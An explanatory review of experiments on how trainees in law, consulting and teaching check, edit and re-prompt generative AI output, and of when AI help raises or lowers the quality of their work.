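# Checking, editing and re-prompting AI work in professional training: when AI help improves quality and when it lowers it

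## Work products, trainees and the qualities that are judged

AI-assisted work in professional training is work that people do with generative AI while they are still learning the job. Generative AI here mostly means large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and produce text or code in response to a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. A law student might use one to summarise cases for a memo, a student engineer to draft a specification, and a new translator to get a first version. Whether the work comes out better or worse depends a good deal on what the person does with the output.

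A work product is the finished thing a professional hands over, such as a memo, a specification or a translation. A trainee is a student or junior professional who is still learning the skill that the work product requires. An experienced lawyer writes a memo only for the memo itself, but a trainee also writes it to learn, and a supervisor who reads only the memo cannot see what the trainee learned.

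Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the two results into a formal model. A student divides effort between research and writing. Both activities produce knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. An AI that acts as a tutor increases how much the student learns from each hour of reading. When an AI writes the essay, the student's own effort no longer improves what gets handed in, so the student puts less into both activities and learns less. A student can therefore hand in a good essay while knowing little about its subject, so researchers also measure unassisted performance, meaning what a person can do once the AI is gone.

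### One memo, four decisions

Oversight means judging an AI output and acting on the judgement. The four basic acts are accepting, editing, re-prompting and rejecting. An invented case illustrates all four.

A café owner rents her premises from a property company, and the roof leaks. A law firm partner asks a trainee for a one-page memo on whether the café owner can repair the roof herself and deduct the cost from her rent. The lease allows this if the company has not made the repair within thirty days of written notice, but so far she has only telephoned the company. The trainee gives a chatbot the lease and the facts and asks for a memo.

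The draft opens with a summary of the facts. The trainee checks it against his notes, finds nothing wrong and accepts it. The next paragraph gives the landlord fourteen days, which he changes to thirty. This is an edit (translators call it post-editing when they correct a machine-made draft by hand). The next four paragraphs cover the general law of landlord and tenant. They are right as far as he can tell, but they don't help the tenant with her leaking ceiling. Fixing them by hand would mean rewriting most of the page, so he goes back to the chatbot, adds that the partner wants a recommendation at the top, and asks for a new version. This is re-prompting, which means changing the instructions or context and asking the AI for a new output. The new version recommends starting repairs at once because the telephone call counted as notice. The call did not count as notice, and the whole argument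 depends on it, so he rejects the draft. He writes the recommendation himself, which is to send written notice today and then wait thirty days.

Real behaviour does not always fit simple categories. When Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) classified journal entries from first-year software engineering students in Sydney for *Beyond Correctness*, they needed a further category for students who asked the AI to explain its output and changed nothing.

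Acceptance is the hardest of the four to interpret, because an untouched paragraph looks the same whether the trainee checked it against the file or never read it. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) starts from the same problem, since students' observable decisions may not capture how well they judged. Careless acceptance can also have different causes, including anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of an existing draft on what the editor writes or leaves unchanged. It would have affected the trainee if he had corrected the number but kept a structure he would never have chosen himself. Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion when one's own evidence points the other way, and experimenters study it by giving people wrong suggestions. The trainee would have shown this bias if he had kept "fourteen days" with the lease open in front of him.

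Researchers who measure checking need two figures. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Both are needed because a reviewer who flags everything catches every fault but also flags every sound output.

### Why one mark for quality is not enough

Suppose the trainee now asks the chatbot to polish his finished memo. The new version has headings and a clearer order, but it replaces "within thirty days of written notice" with "promptly once notified". The memo is better organised but less precise, and a single overall mark might well go up even though the vaguer wording could lose the client her deduction.

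Daniel Schwarcz suspects that something like this happened in an experiment he ran with three fellow law professors at the University of Minnesota. About 100 upper-level law students took part, and according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, some of the stronger memos got worse when the students who wrote them revised them with AI. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz suggested that the AI had changed the wording in ways that blurred the meaning, and that tired students short of time did not notice. He said this was speculation.

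The remedy is to score each quality attribute of a work product separately, such as its accuracy, completeness, organisation or style. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Roughly half had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked sufficient by itself, but the notes held details that changed the answer. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), and one had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write prompts.

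| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Mean rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Mean time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Anyone who judged the groups by the coherence of their answers would have ranked them in exactly the wrong order for correctness.

Professions judge work by different qualities. Audio description, the spoken narration of what happens on screen for blind and low-vision audiences, has to be well-timed, while a legal memo does not need to be timed in this way. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), a professional describer reviewed drafts and assessed whether each description was true, useful, focused, polished and well-timed.

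The distinction between correctness and fitness for purpose applies across fields. An output is correct if it has no factual, logical or technical errors, and a plausible output is fit for purpose if it suits the particular task, client, audience and constraints. In the café memo, the fourteen days was a failure of correctness, and the overview of landlord and tenant law was a failure of fitness. The trainee can check the number in the lease. He can't look up whether the memo suits this client and this partner, so he needs some idea of what a good memo looks like. Bearman, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, point out that an output can be plausible and relevant and still be too generic, biased or based on outdated assumptions. Public worry about AI has centred instead on hallucinations, which are confident but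 false statements.

Evaluative judgement is education researchers' term for the ability to judge the quality of one's own and others' work. Bearman and colleagues divide it into an internal understanding of what counts as quality and the act of judging a piece of work. Novices tend to apply set criteria one at a time, as with a marking rubric. With experience, people judge a piece of work more as a whole, often without being able to list their reasons.

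Trainees are still acquiring the internal standard of quality they need to judge AI work. RMIT's *Preparing Learners to Think Beyond the Output* adds that evaluative judgement grows out of knowledge of the discipline, and that AI can let novices skip the effort that builds that knowledge. Trainees may also mistake fluent prose for accurate prose. The instructor of the AI course described in *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) looked in students' work for a "fluency-correctness distinction", meaning that the student could tell polished output from accurate output, and found it essentially absent from the first assignment.

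### Three meanings of "guided"

Unguided use means using AI with a minimal prompt, or having access to it with no direction on how to use it. Targeted use means using AI for a specified step or improvement, with stated criteria. Researchers who call AI use "guided" or "structured" may mean any of three different things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for support for another.

Guidance can be included in the prompt. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, draft audio descriptions with two prompts. One was simply "describe the scene". The other supplied professional guidelines, the video's transcript and the descriptions of earlier scenes. The guidance changed the drafts that novices were given to edit, but the novices wrote neither prompt.

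Some interventions train the user instead of changing the software. The consultants' prompting overview, a set of videos and documents, is one example, and its results were mixed. On the brand case, consultants who had the overview were correct less often than those with GPT-4 alone. On a separate set of product-development tasks, their mean quality score was slightly higher, at 5.86 against 5.68.

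The remaining sense is restricting the AI to one step. In the Minnesota experiment, half the students used AI to synthesise a packet of legal sources. Nobody had it for the next two stages, a set of multiple-choice questions and a memo applying the rules to new facts. Everybody had it for the revision. But the students who had AI in the first stage were also told to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, read the sources, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions. The treatment therefore combined restriction with teaching, and we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

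Replying to readers at Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), Schwarcz called the experiment's division into tasks and subtasks "quite artificial" and thought it might be one reason the AI group later did well without AI. He advises confining AI to narrow, well-defined parts of a project. That seems sensible, but the experiment compared students with and without AI at the synthesis stage, so it did not test whether confined use is better than unconfined use.

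### Reading the experiments

In Contractor and Reyes's spring 2025 experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They then took a short test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

For each time slot, the researchers chose at random which of two computer labs could use AI. Random assignment matters because students who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not in ability, diligence or other ways. Here the two groups had nearly identical average grades, 3.69 and 3.67, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain a later gap. The researchers randomised only permission to use AI, and about 70% of the permitted students used it. The permitted group scored 7.2 percentage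 points higher on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate the effect among students who took up the offer at 10.4 points. Students chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so comparisons between kinds of users are weaker evidence.

They also give the 7.2 points as 0.28 standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are, and dividing by it puts quiz and essay marks on a common scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.28 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. That is large for education, where the median effect was 0.10 SD in a review of 747 randomised trials cited by Contractor and Reyes. The first test had only five questions, so the gain came to about a third of a question. On a test of ten questions a week later, the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD, and the statistical evidence was weaker (p = 0.068, above the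 usual cut-off of 0.05).

Assisted and unassisted essay scores need separate treatment. Graders rated the first essays of the group permitted to use the chatbot 0.34 SD higher, but those scores reflect the joint work of student and chatbot. The group's second essays, written without AI, scored 0.24 SD higher (p = 0.083), and this is the difference that bears on learning.

Essay marks also depend on who gives them. Contractor and Reyes had three or four people mark each essay without knowing who wrote it or whether the author had been allowed AI, which removes one source of prejudice for or against machine help. The graders held master's degrees or doctorates, but not necessarily in anything close to gene editing. This is one reason the researchers averaged the graders' marks with those of an AI model.

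Grading by AI is cheap and increasingly common, and the consulting experiment allows a rare side-by-side comparison with human grading. On the product-development tasks, consultants without AI averaged 4.4 from human graders and 7.1 from GPT-4. AI help added between 1.2 and 1.5 points under both kinds of grading. Because GPT-4's starting marks were higher, the same gain was 30 to 34% by the human marks but only 17 to 19% by GPT-4's. There is no sign here that GPT-4 favoured text it had helped to write, since the human marks showed the larger gain. Even so, percentages from different graders should not go into the same comparison.

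### The age of the models

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, the Middlebury students used GPT-4o, and the Minnesota students used Gemini 2.5 Pro in autumn 2025. All three are much less capable than the models of December 2026, and most of the other experiments on trainees used models from the same period.

The lag is normal in research that evaluates language models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 such papers and found that the median paper tested models weaker than the best available at the time, and that the gap grew each year. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. It was about 10.5 points overall on the capability index used, but only 3.5 among the 746 papers that gave a test date and tested a model with an index score. About half the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

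Findings about error rates go out of date fastest. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, cites a developer's figure of about 45% fewer factual errors for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o on web-search questions, and GPT-5 is now an old model too. A 2024 measurement of how often a chatbot gets a notice period wrong would be mostly of historical interest. Iacono proposes that findings about people and workflow often hold for longer, but acknowledges that nobody has validated this. The proposal is plausible, since the temptation to leave a fluent paragraph unedited probably does not depend much on which model wrote it.

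Schwarcz's own experiments suggest caution, because the levelling effect did not appear in all of them. This effect means that AI help improves weak work more than strong work, or improves weak work while making strong work worse. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that his team found it with GPT-4. When they tested o1, a later OpenAI model, and a tool that retrieves legal sources, the strong students gained as well. The effect returned in the Minnesota revision task, which used a still newer model, and Schwarcz attributes this to the task and the time limit.

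## Which tasks gain from AI help and which suffer

AI help can improve work on one task and worsen it on another, even when both tasks look equally hard to the person doing them. The best-known evidence is the Boston Consulting Group experiment, which was designed to include one task that GPT-4 could do and another that it got wrong.

### Shoes and brands

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 385 of the consultants to the product-development task and the other 373 to the brand case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, as a baseline. About half had been at the firm for a year or less, so they were closer to trainees than experienced consultants would be. All the consultants had reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost recognition that counted towards their bonuses.

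The product task was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Consultants without AI completed 82% of the steps, those with GPT-4 completed 91%, and those with GPT-4 and the overview completed 93%. The AI groups also reached the last step about a quarter sooner. The quality of their answers was roughly 30% higher, with gains in the creative, analytical, writing and persuasive steps.

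GPT-4 seems to have improved the shoe ideas, but by less than it improved the finished answers. To check whether fluent prose had simply impressed the business-school graders, Dell'Acqua and colleagues hired design students with experience of footwear, whose marks for the whole task showed a slightly larger gain. When designers scored each idea separately for creativity, ignoring grammar and spelling, the gain was only 12 to 14%.

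Weaker consultants improved more with AI. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), AI users in the bottom half at baseline improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%. This probably overstates how much AI narrows the gap, because some people land in the bottom half through bad luck and would tend to do better on the next task with or without AI.

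In the brand case, by contrast, consultants with AI gave fewer correct answers than those without it. The team had adapted a case of the kind the firm uses in job interviews and tested versions until they had one that GPT-4 could not solve from the instructions and files alone. The result therefore shows what people do when the AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary consulting work. It also comes from a single task.

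Wrong answers were also more persuasive when AI had helped to write them. Graders who did not know the right brand scored each recommendation for coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and those with GPT-4 scored about one and a half points higher, so a busy partner would have had more trouble spotting the AI-assisted mistakes. Consultants with a year or less at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose correctly, after allowing for which group they were in.

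The prompting overview seems to have lowered the share of correct answers on the brand case, which was 71% with GPT-4 alone and 60% with the overview as well. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap suggests, because a difference that large could arise by chance a little under one time in ten. The evidence that consultants with the overview spent less time on the case is much stronger. They may have trusted GPT-4 more once they felt they knew how to use it, but the experiment did not test this.

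### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks that AI help improves and tasks that it worsens the "jagged technological frontier". It is jagged because tasks that feel equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides, so a consultant cannot rely on handing over the easy work and keeping the rest. The shoe task and the brand case fell on opposite sides, although the designers had aimed to make them similarly complex.

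A single assignment can include both work that AI does well and work that is beyond it. GPT-4 could argue well for a brand but could not choose the right one, so a consultant who judged it by the quality of its argument would have had no warning that its choice was wrong.

Language models have abilities that their developers did not plan. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that developers offered no guidance on how best to use the models, so people learned by trial and error. This works badly when failures look like successes. For example, a consultant who has just had good help with a press release has good reason to expect good help with the brand case.

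The frontier also moves. A new model can bring any given task inside it, so we can't assume that a current one would choose the wrong brand. The unevenness across tasks may last longer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer quoted by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, attributes it to training, in which models improve fastest near subjects where a computer can check the answers automatically. Such checking is much easier in mathematics and programming than in deciding whether a memo suits a client.

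### Law students with GPT-4

Changes over time are easier to see in law, because overlapping teams of researchers ran similar experiments with successive tools. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had 60 Minnesota law students each complete four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, some with GPT-4 and some without. The tasks were to draft a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. The students had several hours of training first, and the graders did not know who had used AI.

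GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly. Average time fell by 24%, 32%, 21% and 12% on the four tasks. Measured on a 4.0 scale, quality rose on three of them, by 0.17, then 0.24, then 0.07 points, and fell by 0.07 on the last. Even the largest gain was smaller than the step from a B plus to an A minus, which is usually about a third of a point. If the figures follow the article's task order, quality improved most on the contract and fell slightly on the client memo.

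Where GPT-4 improved quality, the weakest students gained most, but slow and fast students saved about the same amount of time. A trainee whose work is already good might therefore finish sooner without producing better work.

Before seeing their grades, these students also correctly said that AI had improved their speed more than their quality, and they identified the tasks on which quality had risen most. Choi and colleagues conclude that lawyers could use AI selectively, where it helps most. This seems to conflict with the idea of an invisible frontier, but the two experiments tested different judgments. The students looked back over several finished tasks and judged where AI had been useful in general, while the consultants had to notice, halfway through one case, that a particular answer was wrong.

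Human involvement did not always improve the result. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2025) found that GPT-4 with the best prompts scored higher on law exams than the average student who had access to it. However, unlike an exam question, which contains nearly everything needed to answer it, a real client's problem often depends on facts that nobody has written down yet.

### Reasoning models and legal retrieval

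*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool that were available by autumn 2024. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research tool that combines ready-made prompts with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model so that its answer can be based on real sources.

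The participants were 127 students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools. Each did six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, and the tools rotated so that every assignment was done all three ways. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists which assignments improved:

| Assignment | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal memo for a partner | Better | Better |
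| Written analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Motion to consolidate (asking a court to combine cases) | Better | Better |
| Persuasive letter about a non-compete clause | Better | No clear gain |
| Email to a client | No clear gain | Better |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |

The gains were much larger than those with GPT-4. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of about 10 to 28% with o1-preview and 8 to 15% with Vincent on the assignments that improved. Both tools also cut the time taken on five of the six assignments, by 12 to 28% with o1-preview and 14 to 37% with Vincent.

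Better models are probably why the later trial found a gain in quality as well as speed, but the two trials used different assignments, so the choice of tasks may explain some of the change. In the later trial, neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, yet the contract appears to have been the task that gained most from GPT-4 in the earlier one. The non-disclosure agreement was the later trial's only transactional task, meaning one that sets up a deal rather than dealing with a dispute, so it is weak evidence that AI cannot help with transactional work.

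### Better written, but not reliably more accurate

The graders in the later trial scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism separately. Both tools improved organisation, clarity and professionalism on several assignments. o1-preview also improved the analysis on three of the six, whereas earlier models had mostly improved the presentation of legal work.

The accuracy results were less encouraging. LawSites reports that o1-preview improved accuracy only where students had to focus on a single document supplied with the assignment, the complaint. According to Law360, Vincent did not improve it much on any assignment and lowered it on one. The graders also counted hallucinations, such as invented cases, and found 11 in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI. With roughly 250 pieces of work in each condition, the difference between 3 and 4 is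 not meaningful. Hallucinations were uncommon in all three conditions, but even one invented case can get a lawyer into serious trouble with a court.

The overall quality score can hide this. The trial's entry in the public AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines overall quality as the average of the five attributes, each scored from 1 to 7. If a memo scores 4 on every attribute, and AI raises organisation, clarity and professionalism to 5 but lowers accuracy to 3, the average rises by 10%, from 4 to 4.4, even though the memo is less accurate.

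The productivity figures also need careful reading. Schwarcz and colleagues report gains of 50 to 130% on five of the six assignments, but they define productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes taken. By that measure, a memo that scores 6 after two hours is less productive than one that scores 4 after one hour, even though most clients would prefer the better memo. The students also reported their own times.

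J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, said that "by and large you're not any worse off using AI as a tool" (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The results support him on overall quality, but less well on accuracy, which is what a supervising lawyer most needs to check.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the trial. OpenAI and vLex, the company behind Vincent, gave participants free access but no funding. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, after it had finished, so the registration does little to rule out that they chose the measures after seeing the results. And because Vincent combines retrieval with ready-made prompts, the trial can't show which of the two helped. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Towards a Promising LLM Architecture for Legal Work*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reports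 that Vincent did best on narrow issues that the prompt set out clearly.

The students' impressions were unreliable this time. They thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent for quality, but o1-preview improved quality more. People may find it easier to notice that AI helped with a contract than to tell which of two tools helped more.

The time needed to check AI work also affects whether a task is worth giving to AI. In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), Schwarcz says that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted legal work has often taken longer than doing the work without AI, or has led to worse work, especially for highly skilled lawyers and where precision matters more than cost. He thinks newer tools have begun to change this.

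### The form of the help

In all these experiments the AI could write the work product. AI can also help people read, and the form of that help matters a great deal. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 students from nine American law schools to read three complaints and answer questions about them. Some questions had definite answers in the text, such as the state where a company had its address for service. Others asked whether the plaintiff should win, and why.

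The researchers divided students into four groups, which saw a one-sentence AI summary of the complaint, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. For the highlighting, the screen showed words in darker blue if the model had given them more weight when writing the summary.

Students with no help took just over 22 minutes on average. Those with highlighting alone took under 16, a saving of 30%. Those with the summary alone were no faster than those with no help. Students with both saved less time than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. Students with highlighting wrote explanations of about the same length as the others and were as likely to scroll to the end of the complaint, so they don't seem to have saved time by reading or writing less.

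The summaries probably failed because they lacked the information students needed. One described the defendant's wrongful attempt to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false and misleading information, which doesn't help a student who needs an address. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that summaries might work better in a search for relevant precedents, where a reader wants to know quickly what each case is about.

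It is less clear why the highlighting worked. Students with highlighting did no better than the others on the questions whose answers it had marked, so it probably didn't help just by marking answers. It also didn't seem to make them overconfident. In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, the same kind of highlighting cut the time two legal experts needed to review a summary from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that the document and its summary had in common saved no time. Two versions of the same feature can have quite different effects, and it would have been hard to predict which would work.

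Highlighting has the advantage of leaving the reading and the answer to the trainee, with no finished paragraph to accept without checking. This is a reason to expect fewer unnoticed errors than with a drafted answer, but the experiment does not show it, because the researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had judged the AI summary ready to publish. Only 58 of the 100 complaints they considered met that standard. The experiment also does not show what happens when the highlighting draws attention to the wrong passage.

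The finding of "no measured loss" is also limited because the statistical test could rule out a difference in accuracy of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. The students had no deadline and received $20 regardless of how well they did, so they could take as long as they needed to find the answers. The data date from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although a contract guaranteed the researchers' independence. The finding most likely to hold up is the general one that more AI help is not always better and that a tool has to suit the question the reader is trying to answer.

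### Lesson plans

Poet and Aston's *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* describes a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English schools during the summer term of 2024. Half the schools used ChatGPT, with a guide, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, and the other half avoided generative AI. The teachers had nine years' experience on average, so the trial provides limited evidence about trainees.

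Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31% less than the 82 minutes the others spent, even though they typically used it for only about a third of the lessons. They mostly asked it for questions and quizzes, ideas for activities and adaptations of existing material, and kept using their departments' own slides and worksheets for the rest. The time saved may partly reflect good choices about when to use ChatGPT.

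A panel of science teachers who did not know the purpose of the trial ranked samples of the lesson materials and found no difference in quality. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on time saved, because the teachers in the trial sent in fewer materials than the researchers had hoped for and chose which ones to send. If most of them sent their best worksheets, the comparison could miss a decline in the ordinary ones.

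According to the interviews, ChatGPT's usual style was also too dense for many of the pupils, and teachers who adapted materials successfully usually specified a reading age. An experienced teacher can see at a glance that a class of eleven-year-olds won't follow a paragraph, but a trainee in the first month may not.

The one experiment here with trainee teachers is very small. Edraga (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of ChatGPT on lesson plan development*, randomly divided 16 third-year students at a Philippine university into two groups of eight. Both groups planned a lesson on the same topic in the same time, one with ChatGPT and one without. Three experts in teaching Filipino then scored the plans out of 5 without knowing which group had written them.

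| | ChatGPT | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Depth of content | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Creativity | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Fit with curriculum and learners | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Edraga reports that the first three differences are statistically significant. But each group had eight plans, so three plans scoring one point higher would produce a gap of about 0.4. The results are best treated as tentative suggestions for further study.

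The two sample plans that Edraga prints, both for a lesson on adjectives for twelve- and thirteen-year-olds, make the hint more convincing. The AI plan begins with a picture of a park and moves on to a worksheet. The student's plan begins with a photograph of the market in the pupils' own district, asks groups to describe local places such as the school, the plaza and the sea, and ends with a paragraph about a favourite spot in their home town. Unlike the AI plan, which would suit any class in the country, the student's plan required knowing where the pupils lived.

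This may also explain why AI lowered creativity here and raised it among the consultants. The consultants needed many ideas for a market that few of them knew personally, and a model trained on a lot of text can supply those quickly. The trainee teachers already knew the best material, and those who started from ChatGPT's plan may have been less likely to use it. "Creativity" on a marking rubric can refer to very different abilities, so a finding that AI helps with creative work in one profession may not hold in another.

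### A test for a new task

A trainee can't look up whether AI will improve or worsen their work on a new assignment, because the experiments cover only a few dozen tasks, mostly with models that are now old. The experiments suggest two questions to ask before using a chatbot, but none tested those questions as a decision rule.

The more important factor is whether the trainee would recognise a wrong answer. The students in Nielsen and colleagues' study generally could, because the answer was somewhere in the complaint and they knew when they had found it. Students who thought they had done well were usually right. In the brand case, the answer could not be looked up, so trainees could catch GPT-4's mistake only by working through the spreadsheet and the interviews properly.

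A good way to tell whether a task will gain from AI help is to write down, before asking the AI, what a wrong answer would look like and where to check it. This is easy for a list of cases, since a trainee can check whether each case exists and supports the point. It is harder for a non-disclosure agreement, because a trainee can check every clause and still not notice that one is missing. If the trainee can't say how an answer might be wrong, it is better to do the first task of that kind by hand or to ask someone who can.

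Supervisors can go further by testing the AI on an old assignment whose answer they know, roughly as Dell'Acqua's team did when they designed the brand case. One good result doesn't prove much, so they should try several assignments, including one with an important detail buried in the notes. They should also repeat the test when the model changes.

Whether AI helps also depends on which aspect of quality matters most. If the trainee has the facts right and needs the work to be clearer or better organised, AI will probably help. It made the consultants' recommendations more coherent, the law students' work clearer and the trainee teachers' plans better organised. Results for accuracy are mixed, and the best came when one document contained everything the student needed. If the work depends on knowing a particular client or class, the trainee should add that knowledge before the AI supplies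 something generic.

Time saved is a poor guide to either question. Poet and Aston found that teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time with ChatGPT, but noted that checking its output may be more work for them. A trainee biology teacher covering a lesson on electric circuits will probably save more time than a physicist would, but is much less likely to notice a wrong answer in the output.

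## When to bring the AI in: first draft or final revision

A trainee can ask AI for a first draft and work from it, or write their own and ask AI to improve it at the end. The Minnesota experiment is the best evidence on this choice because it used AI at both the start and the end of a single project. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*.

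### Four tasks in three hours

The students played associates at a law firm. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, a partner emailed them five sources about servitudes on personal property. These are conditions that stay with an object when it changes hands, such as a ban on resale. The partner asked for the elements of the rule, its exceptions and how they fit together. A second email described a client's situation and asked for the strengths and weaknesses of the client's position, the arguments to make and answers to the other side.

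| Task | Time limit | Who had Gemini | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis memo | 75 minutes | Half the students | Much better and faster with AI |
| Closed-book questions | 10 minutes | Nobody | No loss from earlier AI use |
| Application memo | 60 minutes | Nobody | Better after earlier AI use |
| Revision of that memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | Weak memos improved, strong ones got worse |

Studies outside law had found that people engage less carefully with their material when AI helps them. The researchers therefore predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that the group using AI early would do worse once it no longer had the AI. The group instead did better, so the researchers are unlikely to have designed the experiment to produce that result.

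Minnesota Law puts the gain from AI on the synthesis memo at 50 to 70%, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* puts it at nearly 60%. The time savings were much smaller. In an exchange at Leiter Reports, Schwarcz said the group without AI averaged 69 minutes, and a reader said the group with AI averaged 61. Gemini can write a 750-word memo in under a minute, so the AI group must have spent most of the hour on something else, presumably the reading and checking that the researchers had told them to do.

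That hour matters because a better memo is weak evidence that the student knows more. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and work, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that novices' gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", which means handing in the AI's output unchanged. Students who had done that would probably have struggled with the application memo, but these students did well on it.

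The same reader objected that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the sources, which would have made the AI group look good by comparison. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages and under 5,000 words, that his team had tested the time limit in advance, and that the students had money at stake. He also took the 69-minute average as a sign that they had enough time, but it could equally suggest they didn't, since an average that close to the limit means many students were still working near the end. He accepted that some would have done better with more time. The experiment therefore shows the effect of early AI help under a deadline, which is how lawyers often work, but students with more time might gain less from it.

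### Better understanding or better notes

Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that the AI group's advantage on the application memos disappears once the researchers control for how well each student did on the synthesis. He concludes that the group wrote better memos because AI had helped them understand the rule, and they carried that understanding into the next task.

The AI group may also have written better application memos because they had better notes. Midwest Frontier AI points out that students could consult their own synthesis memos while writing the application memo, which would help the AI group even if they had understood no more than the other students. This explanation also predicts that the advantage disappears among students with equally good synthesis memos, so the statistical check can't separate the effect of better notes from that of better understanding.

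The closed-book questions are a purer test of understanding because students answered them without notes, sources or AI. For this measure, the paper's abstract, reprinted in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), reports only that early AI use did not reduce comprehension, and mentions no gain. With just six questions and about 50 students in each group, the test could miss a difference of half a question.

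The distinction may not matter much for a law firm, since its lawyers will normally have their notes, but it matters more for teaching. Schwarcz hopes the benefit will extend to oral argument and client meetings, which would require real understanding because a lawyer can't keep looking down at a memo. To test for that understanding, researchers could take away everyone's notes before the application task, or give some of the students without AI a good memo written by someone else.

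### Did AI make the strong memos worse?

The team expected AI revision to improve every memo, especially the weak ones. The weak memos did improve, but many of the strong ones showed, in the paper's words, "a modest deterioration". This decline occurred only at the last stage. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI the Devil?* wrongly attributes it to bringing AI in early, which would reverse the experiment's practical lesson.

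Schwarcz suspects that the AI blurred the wording of the strong memos, and he thinks it also made them more repetitive. He adds that writers easily overlook ambiguity in their own prose because they already know what they meant. A reader at Leiter Reports suggested that the best memos also lost detail and creativity. Both accounts are impressions, which researchers could test by scoring each quality separately.

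The evidence that AI caused the decline is also weaker than it looks, because all the students revised their memos with Gemini and there was no comparison group revising by hand. Tired people who reopen good work with 20 minutes left can make it worse without AI.

The other difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. A memo's grade depends partly on its quality and partly on how it happened to strike the grader that day. Suppose two gradings of the same memos have a correlation of 0.8. Memos that scored 10 points above the average the first time will score about 8 points above it the second time, even if nobody changed a word. Memos that scored 10 points below will rise to about 8 below. Anyone who sorted memos by their first grade would see weak ones improving and strong ones declining, which is the pattern the Minnesota team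 found.

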